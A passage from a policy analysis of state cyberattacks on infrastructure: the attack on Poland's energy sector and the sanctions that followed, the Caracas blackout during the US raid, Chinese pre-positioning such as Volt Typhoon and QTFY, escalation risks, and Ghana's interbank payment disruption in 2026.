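Polish officials at first disagreed about how serious the attack was. On 14 January Tusk said that Poland had thwarted it and that the system was never at risk, but a senior minister said that the attack had come "very close" to causing a blackout. CERT Polska's analysis supports Tusk's account for the national grid.

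Sources also disagree on whether 500,000 people could have lost electricity or heating. Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland's Energy Grid Used a Wiper* reported in January that, according to the Polish authorities, 500,000 people could have lost power. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* repeated this claim in July. Ormiston (2026), reporting for Euronews on the same day, wrote that half a million could have lost heating. Heating fits better, since the figure closely matches the number of customers who get their heat from the larger plant. Losing heat in a hard frost can kill people, so the threat was still serious, but a government that speaks of a blackout is describing an attack on the grid, which is a different and more familiar kind of crisis.

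The EU and Britain responded jointly on 13 July 2026, 28 weeks after the attack. The EU froze the assets of nine people and four organisations and banned the nine people from travelling to the EU. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations. It was the first time the two had adopted cyber sanctions in parallel. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls the EU's sanctions its largest cyber package so far.

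Much of the sanctions package had little to do with Poland. The lists included GRU officers, makers of password-stealing software, and people who run a pro-Kremlin media company. The British announcement singled out three senior GRU officers, although it blamed the FSB for the Polish attack. *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) points out that the EU did not put the 16th Centre itself on this list. The sanctions are best understood as a response to Russian hacking in general, with the Polish attack as the most serious example.

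France said it would summon the Russian ambassador, mainly over spying on French targets. In its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026), the Polish government welcomed the sanctions and promised to use "all available diplomatic tools". None of these governments announced that it was expelling Russian diplomats. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that a month earlier President Putin had called European accusations of sabotage baseless.

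### NATO's position

Two articles of NATO's founding treaty could have applied. Under Article 4, any member can call for consultations when it believes its security is threatened. Under Article 5, the members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, and each takes the action it considers necessary, which may include force. Since 2014 NATO has held that a cyberattack could lead its members to invoke Article 5, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. They have never said how much damage would be enough.

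NATO did not mention either article or name Poland in its July 2026 statement, which HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities* prints in full. It called Russia's activities a threat to its members' security and said it was ready to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing". It only "took note" of what Britain and the EU had said about who was responsible.

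The wording was routine for NATO. Its *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) had condemned a campaign against an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry, which the Czech government attributed to China. Two months later, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) condemned hacking by the GRU. An attempt to sabotage heating plants in midwinter therefore drew much the same public response from the alliance as an intrusion into a ministry's network, though the allies may have done more in private.

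Poland invoked NATO's Article 4 in September 2025, within hours of Russian drones entering its airspace, but it does not appear to have done so over the cyberattack. Radar had tracked the drones, and they left wreckage to photograph. In the first days of January, Poland had no public evidence of who had carried out the cyberattack and no harm that its citizens could see.

### Attempt or outcome

The attack was minor if the allies judge it by its outcome. The attackers disabled equipment at about 30 substations, destroyed some data and briefly stopped one turbine. Most governments use scale and effects to decide whether a cyberattack counts as an armed attack, and this one fell far short. To judge it as an attempt, the allies have to know what the attackers were trying to do.

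The attackers certainly meant to destroy things. When the wiper failed at the large plant, they rebuilt it and tried again within hours, and at the other sites they changed settings in ways that would slow repairs. They also meant to stop production at the smaller plant, since they studied its network for a week and then directly targeted the turbine's controllers.

It is much less clear that they were trying to cut off heat to half a million people. The wiper at the large plant could not operate industrial equipment, and the attackers left generation running at the farms although they could probably have interrupted it. They may not have known how, since Dragos thinks a larger effect would have required better knowledge of each site or access to more sites. Or they may have limited the damage deliberately, as a warning of the measured kind that Russian military writers describe. The attack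 on the smaller plant counts against that reading, because a warning has to be recognized as an attack. The attackers took great care to destroy the evidence there, and the victim mistook the damage for a contractor's maintenance error.

There is still a good argument for responding to failed attempts. If only outcomes count, a country with good defences loses its grounds for responding, and the attacker can keep trying with few consequences until an attack succeeds. The large plant escaped serious damage because of its security software, so the outcome should not count in Russia's favour.

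But the more forceful the response, the more certain a government needs to be about what the attacker intended, and that certainty comes slowly. Governments can hold off on sanctions, expulsions and criminal charges until they have investigated, and can withdraw them if the investigators turn out to be wrong. They usually cannot delay military force that long, and they cannot undo it. On 29 December Poland could not have proved which agency had attacked it, and staff at the one plant where the attackers had stopped production thought a contractor had made a mistake. It therefore makes sense to punish a failed attack as an attempt, with measures short of force, and to reserve force for serious harm that has happened or is clearly about to happen. By that standard the allies were right not to treat the attack as an act of war, but the penalty for the attempt was weak because it took more than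 six months and the EU left the unit it blamed off its sanctions list.

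## The Caracas blackout of January 2026

Five days after the attack on Poland, in the early hours of 3 January 2026, parts of Caracas lost power during an American raid. More than 150 aircraft supported a force that flew in by helicopter, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to face drug charges. The raid killed at least 24 Venezuelan security officers, as Garcia Cano, Madhani and Janetsky reported in *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation* (2026). President Trump hinted the same day that American forces had cut the power, and much of the press took this to mean a cyberattack, though the public evidence does not settle whether there was one.

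### What officials said

In the *Statement on U.S. Action in Venezuela* (Trump, 2026), President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have" with turning off most of the lights in Caracas. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, then said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects", according to the transcript *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (Senate Democrats, 2026). Caine did not say what the effects were, and neither man mentioned a cyberattack on the grid.

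Later on-the-record statements added little. Three days after the raid, Trump told Republican lawmakers that the power had gone out in "almost the entire country", in a speech carried on CNN's *The Situation Room* (2026). Later that month he credited a secret weapon he called "the Discombobulator" with disrupting Venezuela's defences. Two Pentagon officials then declined to discuss specific capabilities at an open Senate hearing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of Cyber Command praised staff for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission but did not mention electricity.

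The claim of a precise cyberattack comes from unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times in mid-January. They said hackers cut power to most of Caracas for only a few minutes and also interfered with air defence radar, which let the helicopters approach unseen. Some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was staying lost power for much longer, but summaries of the Times report differ on how long. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* gives up to 36 hours, while Goodin (2026), in *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, gives three days. Goodin also notes that the officials did not explain how the hackers did it.

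### The damaged substations

The physical damage is much better documented. On 4 January the state power company, Corpoelec, said the attack had severely damaged two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, and disabled four transmission lines. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in conflicts, published the statement and the exact location of both sites. Videos of a third substation, inside the Fuerte Tiuna military complex, show fires still burning.

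Engineers and military experts reviewed the footage for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*. The footage shows large bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil, and the experts agreed that this damage alone could have caused the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs an industrial security company, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need hackers. The Venezuelan government blamed missiles, but several of the experts thought fire from helicopters and planes was more likely.

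The location of the long outage also points to the substations. ALnavío's *Gobierno de Maduro denuncia sabotaje eléctrico que dejó sin luz*, an earlier report of a fault at the Panamericana substation, lists the areas that substation supplies: Nueva Granada, San Pedro, Santa Mónica, Los Chaguaramos and part of Fuerte Tiuna. Corpoelec listed all of these except Nueva Granada as still without power the day after the raid.

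There is much less evidence of a short outage across most of the city. Witnesses quoted in Reuters' *S004-VENEZUELA PREOCUPACION POBLACION EXPLOSIONES* (2026) described a power cut in the south, near a major military base. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer in Spain with a team in Venezuela, told CyberScoop that power had failed in very few areas and had returned within minutes in some and within a couple of hours in the rest. Corpoelec's list shows that the outage lasted longer than that in the districts near the base. But the list covers only part of the city, even though the company was denouncing the United States and had good reason to mention a wider blackout. The company might still have left out a cut that lasted only a few minutes.

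### Which explanations fit

Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* gives the best arguments for a cyberattack. Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer, noted that the lights went off at once, without the flickering that usually comes with Venezuela's rolling blackouts. Several substations also had power again within two hours, which Barlet thought would have been impossible if the Americans had bombed them.

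These details make an ordinary breakdown unlikely, but they do not rule out gunfire, which can also cut the power instantly. Damage to a substation also does not always cause a long outage. The energy minister said a bullet made a transformer explode in the earlier fault at Panamericana, but crews soon restored service to everyone.

A cyberattack alone could explain outages of a few minutes, but not the bullet holes. The long outage was very likely connected to the damage at the substation that supplied the area. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) states that the blackout did not result from bombed towers or severed lines, which is hard to reconcile with the footage.

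Gunfire and explosives alone are a good explanation for the long outage. They could also have caused short interruptions elsewhere, because a fault at one substation can trip protective equipment at others, cutting power until operators reroute it. This explanation is weaker if most of the capital did lose power at the same moment.

RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* attributes the blackout to jamming and graphite bombs, possibly combined with cyber effects. A graphite bomb scatters conductive fibres that short-circuit electrical equipment, and it can black out a wide area without destroying much. Crews usually have to clear the fibres before restoring power, so a graphite bomb would explain an outage of hours better than one of minutes. RUSI offers no physical evidence that American aircraft dropped one. Jamming disrupts radars and radios, which helps explain why Venezuela's defences failed, but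 it does not cut the power.

If the unnamed officials are right, the best explanation is a cyberattack followed by gunfire. Hackers could have opened breakers across the city for a few minutes while aircraft disabled the substations that supplied the base. Earl Shockley, a former grid operations engineer, suggested this sequence to CyberScoop, with the physical damage meant to keep Venezuela from restoring power quickly. But a woman who lives near Fuerte Tiuna told New Lines Magazine (*After Maduro’s Capture, Venezuelans Now Live in Fear and Uncertainty*) that her power went out after the first explosion, which does not fit this sequence, although one household cannot establish the order of events for a whole city. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices could instead have thrown the switches by hand.

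Gunfire therefore very probably caused the long outage near the base, and a cyberattack may have caused a shorter, wider one. The Takshashila Institution's *Chasing the Cyber Enigma in Venezuela* (2026) concludes that hackers probably manipulated the grid, but it relies on press reports, including the Times account, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Who could turn the lights back on

The claim that the operation was reversible depends on an easily misread phrase. In the passage that the Takshashila Institution quotes, the Times credits the Pentagon with the ability to turn off the lights and "to allow them to be turned back on". SecurityWeek reports instead that the hackers restored the power themselves. If an attacker opens breakers but leaves the equipment intact, the victim's staff can close them again, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015 and 2016. Only an attacker who can close the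 breakers remotely has any control over when the outage ends.

Corpoelec credited its own workers with the repairs it announced. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CyberScoop that a cyberattack "is reversible, so it's temporary". That may be true of the hackers' part in the operation, but residents near the base could not get power back until someone repaired or bypassed the substation equipment damaged by gunfire. If Shockley is right about the purpose of the gunfire, the Americans wanted that part of the blackout to be hard to reverse.

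A short outage does not prove that the attacker planned it to be short. Kyiv's 2016 blackout was short, although Sandworm had apparently been trying to wreck equipment. Better evidence would be control-system logs in which the intruder who opened the breakers also closed them before Corpoelec's staff acted, or plans or software from before the raid that included a step for restoring power. Goodin expects that a real intrusion would have left plenty of traces for independent experts to examine. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos was more doubtful when he spoke to Axios, because Corpoelec may never have collected the necessary data. If he is right, the absence of forensic evidence is only weak evidence against a cyberattack.

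Even with careful planning, hackers who opened breakers in Caracas for only a few minutes could not have been sure that the rest of Venezuela's grid would hold. RUSI argues that poor maintenance makes the system easier to disrupt but the effects harder to contain. In 2019 a blackout spread to at least 18 states and reportedly led to 26 deaths, as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. Most experts blamed neglect and a fire on the lines from the Guri dam, which supplies 70 to 80 percent of the country's electricity. The grid remained fragile after the raid. Ruiz (2026), in *Venezuela Blackouts Spark Street Protests as Grid Deficit Widens*, reported a third night of protests in one state that September.

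### Claiming credit in public

States that disrupt foreign infrastructure usually deny it or say nothing. The United States first acknowledged using offensive cyber operations in 2016, against Islamic State, and Britain followed in 2018. Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote the RUSI analysis, said in Business Insider's *Trump says the US shut off the lights in Venezuela's capital* (2026) that a confirmed American claim to have caused the blackout would be the most public of its kind.

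Trump's hint did not go that far, but his government kept returning to the subject. In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, the Trump administration (2026) boasted of leaving adversaries "blind and uncomprehending" during the raid and declared them "on notice". CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* contrasts this with earlier administrations, which said almost nothing about offensive capabilities. Rudd later called the raid and cyber operations in the Iran war "prime examples" of integration with other forces, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026).

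The United States lost little by giving up deniability, because its troops had landed in the city and its responsibility was already obvious. Rival governments know who was behind the blackout but not what the hackers can do. The hackers may have switched the capital's power off and on at will, or aircraft may have caused the blackout by firing on three substations while the press credited the hackers. Trump's claim that almost the entire country lost power makes the show of cyber capability even less credible. Cyber Command has little reason to correct him, because any details could help a rival find where it has access. CyberScoop warns that utilities may draw the wrong lesson and spend on digital defences while leaving substations physically exposed.

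The boast also makes it harder for Washington to object when others attack a grid. The United States helped write the 2015 UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure. It could argue that a military base's power supply is a lawful target in an armed conflict, so Caracas sets no precedent for peacetime. But Caine called the raid an "apprehension mission" in support of the Justice Department, which makes that defence awkward. Just Security notes that senior officials have embraced offensive cyber operations as a routine tool of foreign policy, and this may weaken American protests more than a single raid does. It is less clear that other states will show less restraint as a result, since Russia cut the power in Ukraine a decade earlier without an American example.

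A more likely consequence is that people will mistake accidents for attacks. Maduro blamed the 2019 blackout on an American "electromagnetic attack", and most experts dismissed the accusation. The next government that blames Washington for the failure of an ageing grid will be able to quote an American president in support, and its own generals may find the accusation easier to believe.

### Supporting a raid and sending a warning

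A blackout can work as a warning only if the victim knows who caused it, understands what the attacker wants, and has time to give way. The attacker also has to hold back something worse, so that the victim has a reason to comply. A blackout that supports a raid is meant to confuse the defenders as troops arrive, so the attacker wants them to have as little time to think as possible. Trump said that the operation should serve as a warning, but he meant the whole raid, and no demand came with the power cut itself.

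The Caracas case is therefore weak evidence of how a state would respond to a blackout alone. The raid was well above harassment on Kahn's ladder even without the blackout. Venezuela lost its president and at least 24 officers in one night, so its failure to retaliate cannot show that it considered the blackout tolerable. The blackout may also have mattered little to the raid. RUSI considers disabling air defences more important and notes that bombing does this more reliably than hacking. The Takshashila Institution adds that armed forces usually prepare for power failures, although it is unclear how well Venezuela's had done so.

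An earlier cyberattack, in December 2025, is a better example of an early step in conflict. It took down the website of PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, and reportedly halted oil cargo deliveries. A week before the attack, American forces had seized a tanker carrying nearly two million barrels of Venezuelan oil. PDVSA blamed the United States, but independent researchers have not confirmed this. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on security and law, predicted that Venezuela would not retaliate, because it had little skill in cyber operations and Maduro did not want to give Trump an excuse to escalate.

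The raid came within weeks anyway. Caine said that the raiding force had been ready since early December and was waiting for the right conditions, so the timing does not show that the cyberattack led to the raid. The two look more like parallel parts of one pressure campaign than successive steps in an escalation.

Earlier American cyber operations against Maduro's government took place without a military attack. In one, the CIA temporarily disrupted the Venezuelan military's payroll. Lawfare found that these operations achieved their specific objectives, but that nobody had a realistic account of how they would help remove Maduro. A later essay in Lawfare argues that cyber pressure could still be more effective and humane than further military strikes if Washington tied it to limited, precise demands.

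The Caracas blackout matters for the early steps of a conflict because it may change how future victims interpret a power cut. In Caracas, the power failed as the helicopters came in. A government whose capital loses power during a military build-up could therefore reasonably move its leaders and put its air defences on alert instead of waiting for a demand. A rival that had cut the power only as a mild warning might then face armed forces preparing for an invasion.

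## Hidden access to rivals' power grids before any attack

Grid attacks take a long time to prepare, so states have a reason to break into rivals' grids in peacetime. Sandworm's 2015 blackout, for example, took 19 months of preparation. Analysts use the term pre-positioning for gaining and keeping hidden access to a system so that it could be disrupted later. Unused access does no damage, but a government that finds it has to wonder whether an attack is coming.

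### Volt Typhoon in American utilities

The best-documented case is a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and agencies of five governments, including the United States and Britain, published warnings about the group. They had found it in organisations on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft dated the intrusions from mid-2021. Microsoft had medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

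*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory led by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported that hackers had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. Most of the intrusions were in office networks, but in one confirmed case the hackers had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. The American agencies behind the advisory had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology.

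They inferred this purpose from the group's behaviour. Many of the victims were poor targets for a spy. Once the hackers had working passwords, they did little except return, sometimes over several years, to check that the passwords still worked. Security companies had also noticed that the group studied networks without taking data. That last point is weaker than the others, because Dragos told SecurityWeek that in many cases the hackers stole maps of how energy systems are laid out. Such maps would help someone plan a blackout, but would be just as useful to an intelligence officer or someone choosing missile targets.

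The hackers' first known victim among American electric utilities was a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where they stayed for about 300 days. RTO Insider's *Dragos Outlines Voltzite Electric Utility Breach* (2025) dates the discovery to 2023 (Voltzite is Dragos' name for the group). CISA notes that some of the small victims provide critical services to larger organisations or important locations, which may explain why a foreign power would target a town utility.

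In December 2023 the FBI asked a Texas court for permission to remotely delete malicious software from hijacked home and office routers. Volt Typhoon was sending its traffic through these routers, which made the hackers appear to be working near their victims. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* describes hundreds of infected routers, most of them too old to receive security updates. The Justice Department announced the operation at the end of January 2024. It stopped the group from hiding behind these routers but did not remove it from any utility's network.

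China denies running the campaign and accuses American agencies of inventing it. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that a Chinese official, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Most of the American delegation reportedly took this as an indirect admission and a warning.

The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* cites Dragos' finding that Volt Typhoon kept attacking American utilities through 2025 and that investigators may never discover some of the breaches. In October 2026 researchers described Silent Train, a second network of hijacked devices, which the hackers rotate quickly to avoid detection. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that they have used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. Unnamed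 sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, that utilities and Energy Department facilities were also affected. The operation had lasted three years, so it began around the time the FBI was dismantling the first network.

### The group disrupted in August 2026

On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the internet domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and broke into them, and QTRouter disguised where the hackers' traffic came from. The hackers, whom the authorities call QTFY, worked for a company in Nanjing. Their targets included power companies, the Federal Reserve and the Department of Energy.

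The court records suggest that the QTFY campaign was separate from Volt Typhoon. The 2023 affidavit on Volt Typhoon concerns a network of old Cisco and Netgear routers. The 2026 affidavit traces QTFY to the Nanjing company through email accounts and payments for domains, according to a detailed account in The Bureau, a Canadian news site. The Justice Department also listed the operation against Volt Typhoon as one of three earlier operations against Chinese hackers. It is still an inference that the campaigns were separate, because QTFY sold access to its platforms and Volt Typhoon could in principle have been a customer.

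QTFY's purpose also looks different. A researcher at Black Lotus Labs, which had tracked the group for years, told Cybersecurity Dive that this was "a classic espionage campaign" with no destructive components. According to the timeline in FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the group scanned American power companies for weaknesses in May 2024 and tried without success to enter one in March 2025. The timeline does not identify any American power company that the group entered. But it used previously unknown flaws against three Energy Department laboratories in September 2024, and it installed remote-access software on energy systems in Taiwan in 2021.

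The intrusion in Taiwan is harder to dismiss as routine spying, since China might want to cut Taiwan's power in a war. QTFY's hackers also bought and sold access to victims' networks on a freelance market. Access gained to spy on a power company can therefore pass to a buyer with other plans, and the victim might not notice.

### American code in Russia's grid

In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had planted computer code in Russia's power grid the year before. *What a U.S. Operation in Russia Shows About the Limits of Coercion* (Jensen, 2019) describes the operation as part of a campaign to warn Moscow against interfering in the 2018 congressional elections. Cyber Command carried it out under new powers that required less consultation with the rest of the government.

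The evidence is much thinner than for Volt Typhoon. It consists of what unnamed officials told one newspaper, which did not identify the plants or explain what the code could do. President Trump called the story both untrue and "a virtual act of treason", but these accusations conflict, since a false story would be unlikely to reveal a secret. Officials at the National Security Council told the newspaper they had no security concerns about publication of the details, which suggests that some of them wanted Russia to know. The Kremlin's spokesman said that the report, if true, pointed to a hypothetical possibility of cyberwar against Russia. Russia is not publicly known to have retaliated.

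Jensen was troubled by the claim that Cyber Command had acted without notifying the president. Keeping the president uninformed would also have made the warning harder for Moscow to interpret. A threat to black out Russian cities means little unless the president is prepared to carry it out, and the president had publicly denied the operation existed.

### How finding an intruder could lead to war

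In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham give the fullest argument that such access could cause escalation. The paper considers a future crisis between the United States and China. They start by pointing out that a country can build and test a missile at home, but has to prepare a serious cyberattack largely inside the opponent's network, often for months or years. The American military calls this preparation "operational preparation of the environment".

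The victim then has to distinguish preparation for an attack from espionage, the problem that Lin described. Some signs can help. For instance, control systems at a power station hold few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder there is more likely to be preparing an attack. But no sign is conclusive, and an intruder's purpose can change. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the operation behind the first Ukrainian blackout began as espionage.

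In a crisis, such as one set off by a collision between two military aircraft, both governments expect trouble and search their networks more thoroughly. This makes them more likely to find intruders who have been there for years. The intruders' government cannot easily reassure the victim, because explaining what it was doing and where would reveal its access, and the victim has no way to verify a promise not to attack.

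The victim's leaders may then assume the worst, for any of four reasons:

- **Military disadvantage.** They may fear losing the networks their forces depend on, and decide to use those forces while they still work.
- **Hostile intent.** A rival that has just helped to cause a crisis gets little benefit of the doubt, and the intrusion may look like the first sign of an invasion.
- **Emotion.** People who are surprised tend to see an act as deliberate. If they are also angry they take more risks, although fear can make them more cautious.
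- **Poor information.** The specialists who know that such intrusions are routine may not be in the room when senior leaders decide.

If leaders act on that assumption by launching a cyberattack or a military strike, the result is inadvertent escalation.

The American evidence supports the early part of this argument well. In 1998, at a time of tension with Iraq, intruders who turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor broke into the US military's logistics and communications networks. The general in charge of information operations feared that they could delay a deployment. During a Russian intrusion into unclassified networks in 1998 and 1999, the deputy defence secretary told Congress in a classified briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". Officials took both intrusions for something close to an attack, but did not respond to either with force.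 Their known response to the Russians was to spy on them in return.

American policymakers have also recognised the danger that other states will mistake American spying for preparation to attack. The Obama administration tightly controlled operations that might cause escalation. The first Trump administration relaxed these controls, and Cyber Command concluded that most intrusions could not do enough damage to provoke a serious response.

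Buchanan and Cunningham found Chinese writings that acknowledge how hard it is to tell an attack from preparation for one, but none that discuss how the confusion might cause escalation. They worry that a government that has not studied the risk will not manage it. The United States and China also had no crisis hotline for cyber incidents and little prospect of official talks about them. But Buchanan and Cunningham accept that the silence in Chinese writings is ambiguous, since planners may have overlooked the risk or may think that cyberattacks are too weak to be worth fighting over. They conclude only that the risk "cannot be dismissed".

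The argument is also mainly about military command systems and the civilian networks that support them, and it is weaker for other networks. A power company on Guam could count as one of those civilian networks, because an outage there might delay American forces on their way to Taiwan. If hackers threaten a utility that mainly supplies homes, the government can tell it to disconnect its control systems and run the equipment by hand, as Ukrainian companies did. A military strike would be much more dangerous and would not remove software the hackers had already planted.

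### Removal and indictments

The strongest objection is that governments have found many such intrusions without using force over any of them. They have published warnings, removed malicious software and brought criminal charges. In 2024 American authorities disrupted another Chinese group's network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026) reports that Chinese surveillance software was removed from thousands of American computers in 2025. Prosecutors relied on a money-laundering law and on registration payments as small as $43.83 to seize QTFY's domains.

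Russian intrusions drew the same kind of response. In March 2022 the United States unsealed charges against three officers of the FSB's 16th Centre over break-ins at energy companies between 2012 and 2017. The European Union later blamed the same unit for the attack on Poland, so the charges did not end the unit's interest in the energy sector.

The Volt Typhoon case strengthens the objection. Buchanan and Cunningham's argument depends on leaders assuming the worst because they cannot tell what an intruder wants. By February 2024, American agencies had concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing for attacks on infrastructure. The United States still responded with advice to utilities and a court order, so believing the worst about an intruder is evidently not enough to make a government use force.

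However, all of these discoveries came in peacetime, when investigators had months to work and no war seemed imminent. In 2020, Buchanan and Cunningham found no military crisis between the United States and China since both developed these weapons in the mid-2000s, so their theory had never been tested directly. The American agencies said they expected Volt Typhoon to act "in the event of a major crisis or conflict". Officials who tolerate an intrusion when tensions are low could view it very differently if Chinese ships were gathering near Taiwan.

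Removal would also be less useful in a crisis. The United States has been trying to clear Volt Typhoon out of its utilities since 2023 and has not finished, so no president could count on doing it in a few days. On the other hand, after years of publicity, officials in Washington would no longer be surprised to find Chinese hackers in a power company, which weakens the emotional part of the argument. On balance, a discovered intrusion seems unlikely to start a war by itself, but it could matter more if leaders already thought war was close and were looking for signs of when it would begin.

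### Access as a threat

A state might also hope that its access to a rival's grid will deter that rival. A missile can deter in plain view because the other side usually cannot disable it just by knowing that it exists. Access to a grid can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a rival that is shown where the access is can close it.

According to Jensen, one way around this is to sacrifice a less valuable point of access so that the rival worries about the better ones. American hackers could have left code in Russian networks for the Russians to find. But this may reveal more than it seems to, because many countries use similar equipment, and code that Russia discovers can also help China and Iran learn what to look for. The victim may also doubt that the attacker would ever use the access. Jensen asks what Russia would have to do before the United States cut the power in a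 nuclear-armed state, which might see the blackout as the prelude to a first strike.

Volt Typhoon shows that access meant to stay hidden can still serve as a threat. The hackers worked hard to avoid detection, which suggests that they wanted to use the access rather than threaten publicly with it. Their campaign has been publicly known since 2023, but American officials still cannot be sure which utilities they are in. China can therefore benefit from the fear without admitting to any particular intrusion. If the account of the Geneva meeting is right, a Chinese official tried to do just that. But nobody outside China knows how much power the hackers could cut, so American leaders might discount the threat in a crisis, and China could then be tempted to prove them wrong by cutting power.

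### The incentive to use access early

Routine maintenance can end hidden access at any time, and AI systems that find and patch flaws may end it sooner. An attacker who expects to lose access soon has a reason to use it now.

The strength of that reason depends on what the attacker gains by waiting. Suppose war is certain, and a blackout on the first day of an invasion would be three times as valuable to the attacker as one today. Waiting is then the better choice if the access has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving until the invasion. If the attacker still hopes to avoid war, a blackout today might start one, so waiting can make sense even when the access will probably be lost. The pressure to strike early is therefore greatest for a state that has already decided to fight. For a state that has not, losing access is usually less harmful than starting a war, although the access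 may take a year or more to replace.

The pressure to use access before losing it also depends on how many networks a state has entered. A state that has entered only one substation could lose all its access in one discovery, whereas a group inside hundreds of networks can lose a few and wait. By that reasoning, Volt Typhoon's wide reach increases the possible damage but reduces the pressure to use any one point of access. That pressure would rise if the United States began to find and close many of these access points at once. A nationwide search of utilities during a crisis could persuade China that it was about to lose its access and should use it. The same search in a quiet year would mostly delay the hackers.

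## The disruption of Ghana's interbank payments in November 2026

Transfers between Ghana's banks began to fail in late November 2026. By 8 December the government had reported six arrests but had not publicly accused any state or criminal group, whereas American officials who find hidden access in a utility usually have a suspect. Without such an accusation, there is no basis for treating the case as a conflict between states, but it does show what a government faces when payments fail and the public does not know who is responsible.

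### From payday to partial recovery

The disruption became widely visible on Friday 27 November, when many workers were being paid. NIB, Access Bank, GCB Bank and Stanbic Bank told customers that their digital services were down for maintenance, according to *Ghanaian banks face service outages amid cyberattack investigations* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper. Fidelity Bank admitted to technical problems with instant transfers to other banks and to mobile money wallets, accounts that people hold with phone companies. On 30 November, Greig's *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions* (2026) described the outages as a week old, so some may have started before 27 November.

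On Sunday 29 November the Bank of Ghana, the central bank, confirmed the cyberattacks and said there was no sign that customers' deposits had been compromised. The authorities lowered the daily limits on bank accounts and mobile money wallets, and for the first time limited transactions by mobile money agents, the local traders who exchange cash for wallet balances. Banks extended their opening hours. On Monday President John Mahama ordered a task force to report within seven days.

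Significant parts of the payment system were still offline on Wednesday 2 December. The next day the communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, told parliament that eight traditional commercial banks had yet to restore online banking, about a third of Ghana's 23 banks. The New Statesman's *Eight commercial banks still lack online services after cyberattacks* (2026) reports that banks had to meet security requirements before reconnecting. Some branches planned to open that Friday, a public holiday, and on Saturday. By 6 December the central bank considered the attacks largely contained, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026).

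The disruption mainly affected GhIPSS Instant Pay, which moves money directly between banks, and a second channel that connects bank accounts to mobile wallets. Together they carried about 91 billion cedis ($7.7 billion) a month from January to October, or roughly 3 billion a day, according to central bank figures in The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026). The outage could have held up at most that daily amount, since some payments still went through and customers could make others in cash or at a branch.

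In October, transfers between banks made up 94 percent of the value on these channels and averaged 5,871 cedis. Transfers between banks and wallets made up two-thirds of the transactions but averaged about 200 cedis. Losing transfers between banks probably hurt businesses most, while losing transfers between banks and wallets made it harder for households to move their wages into the accounts they spend from. Payments within the mobile money networks continued under the new limits, so people who already had money in a wallet could still spend it. These networks handled 552 billion cedis in October, almost five times as much as the two disrupted channels.

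No official has published the cost of the disruption. News reports often mention 209.7 million cedis in cyber losses, but that is a national total for January to September, before the outage began.

### Whether hackers breached the clearing system

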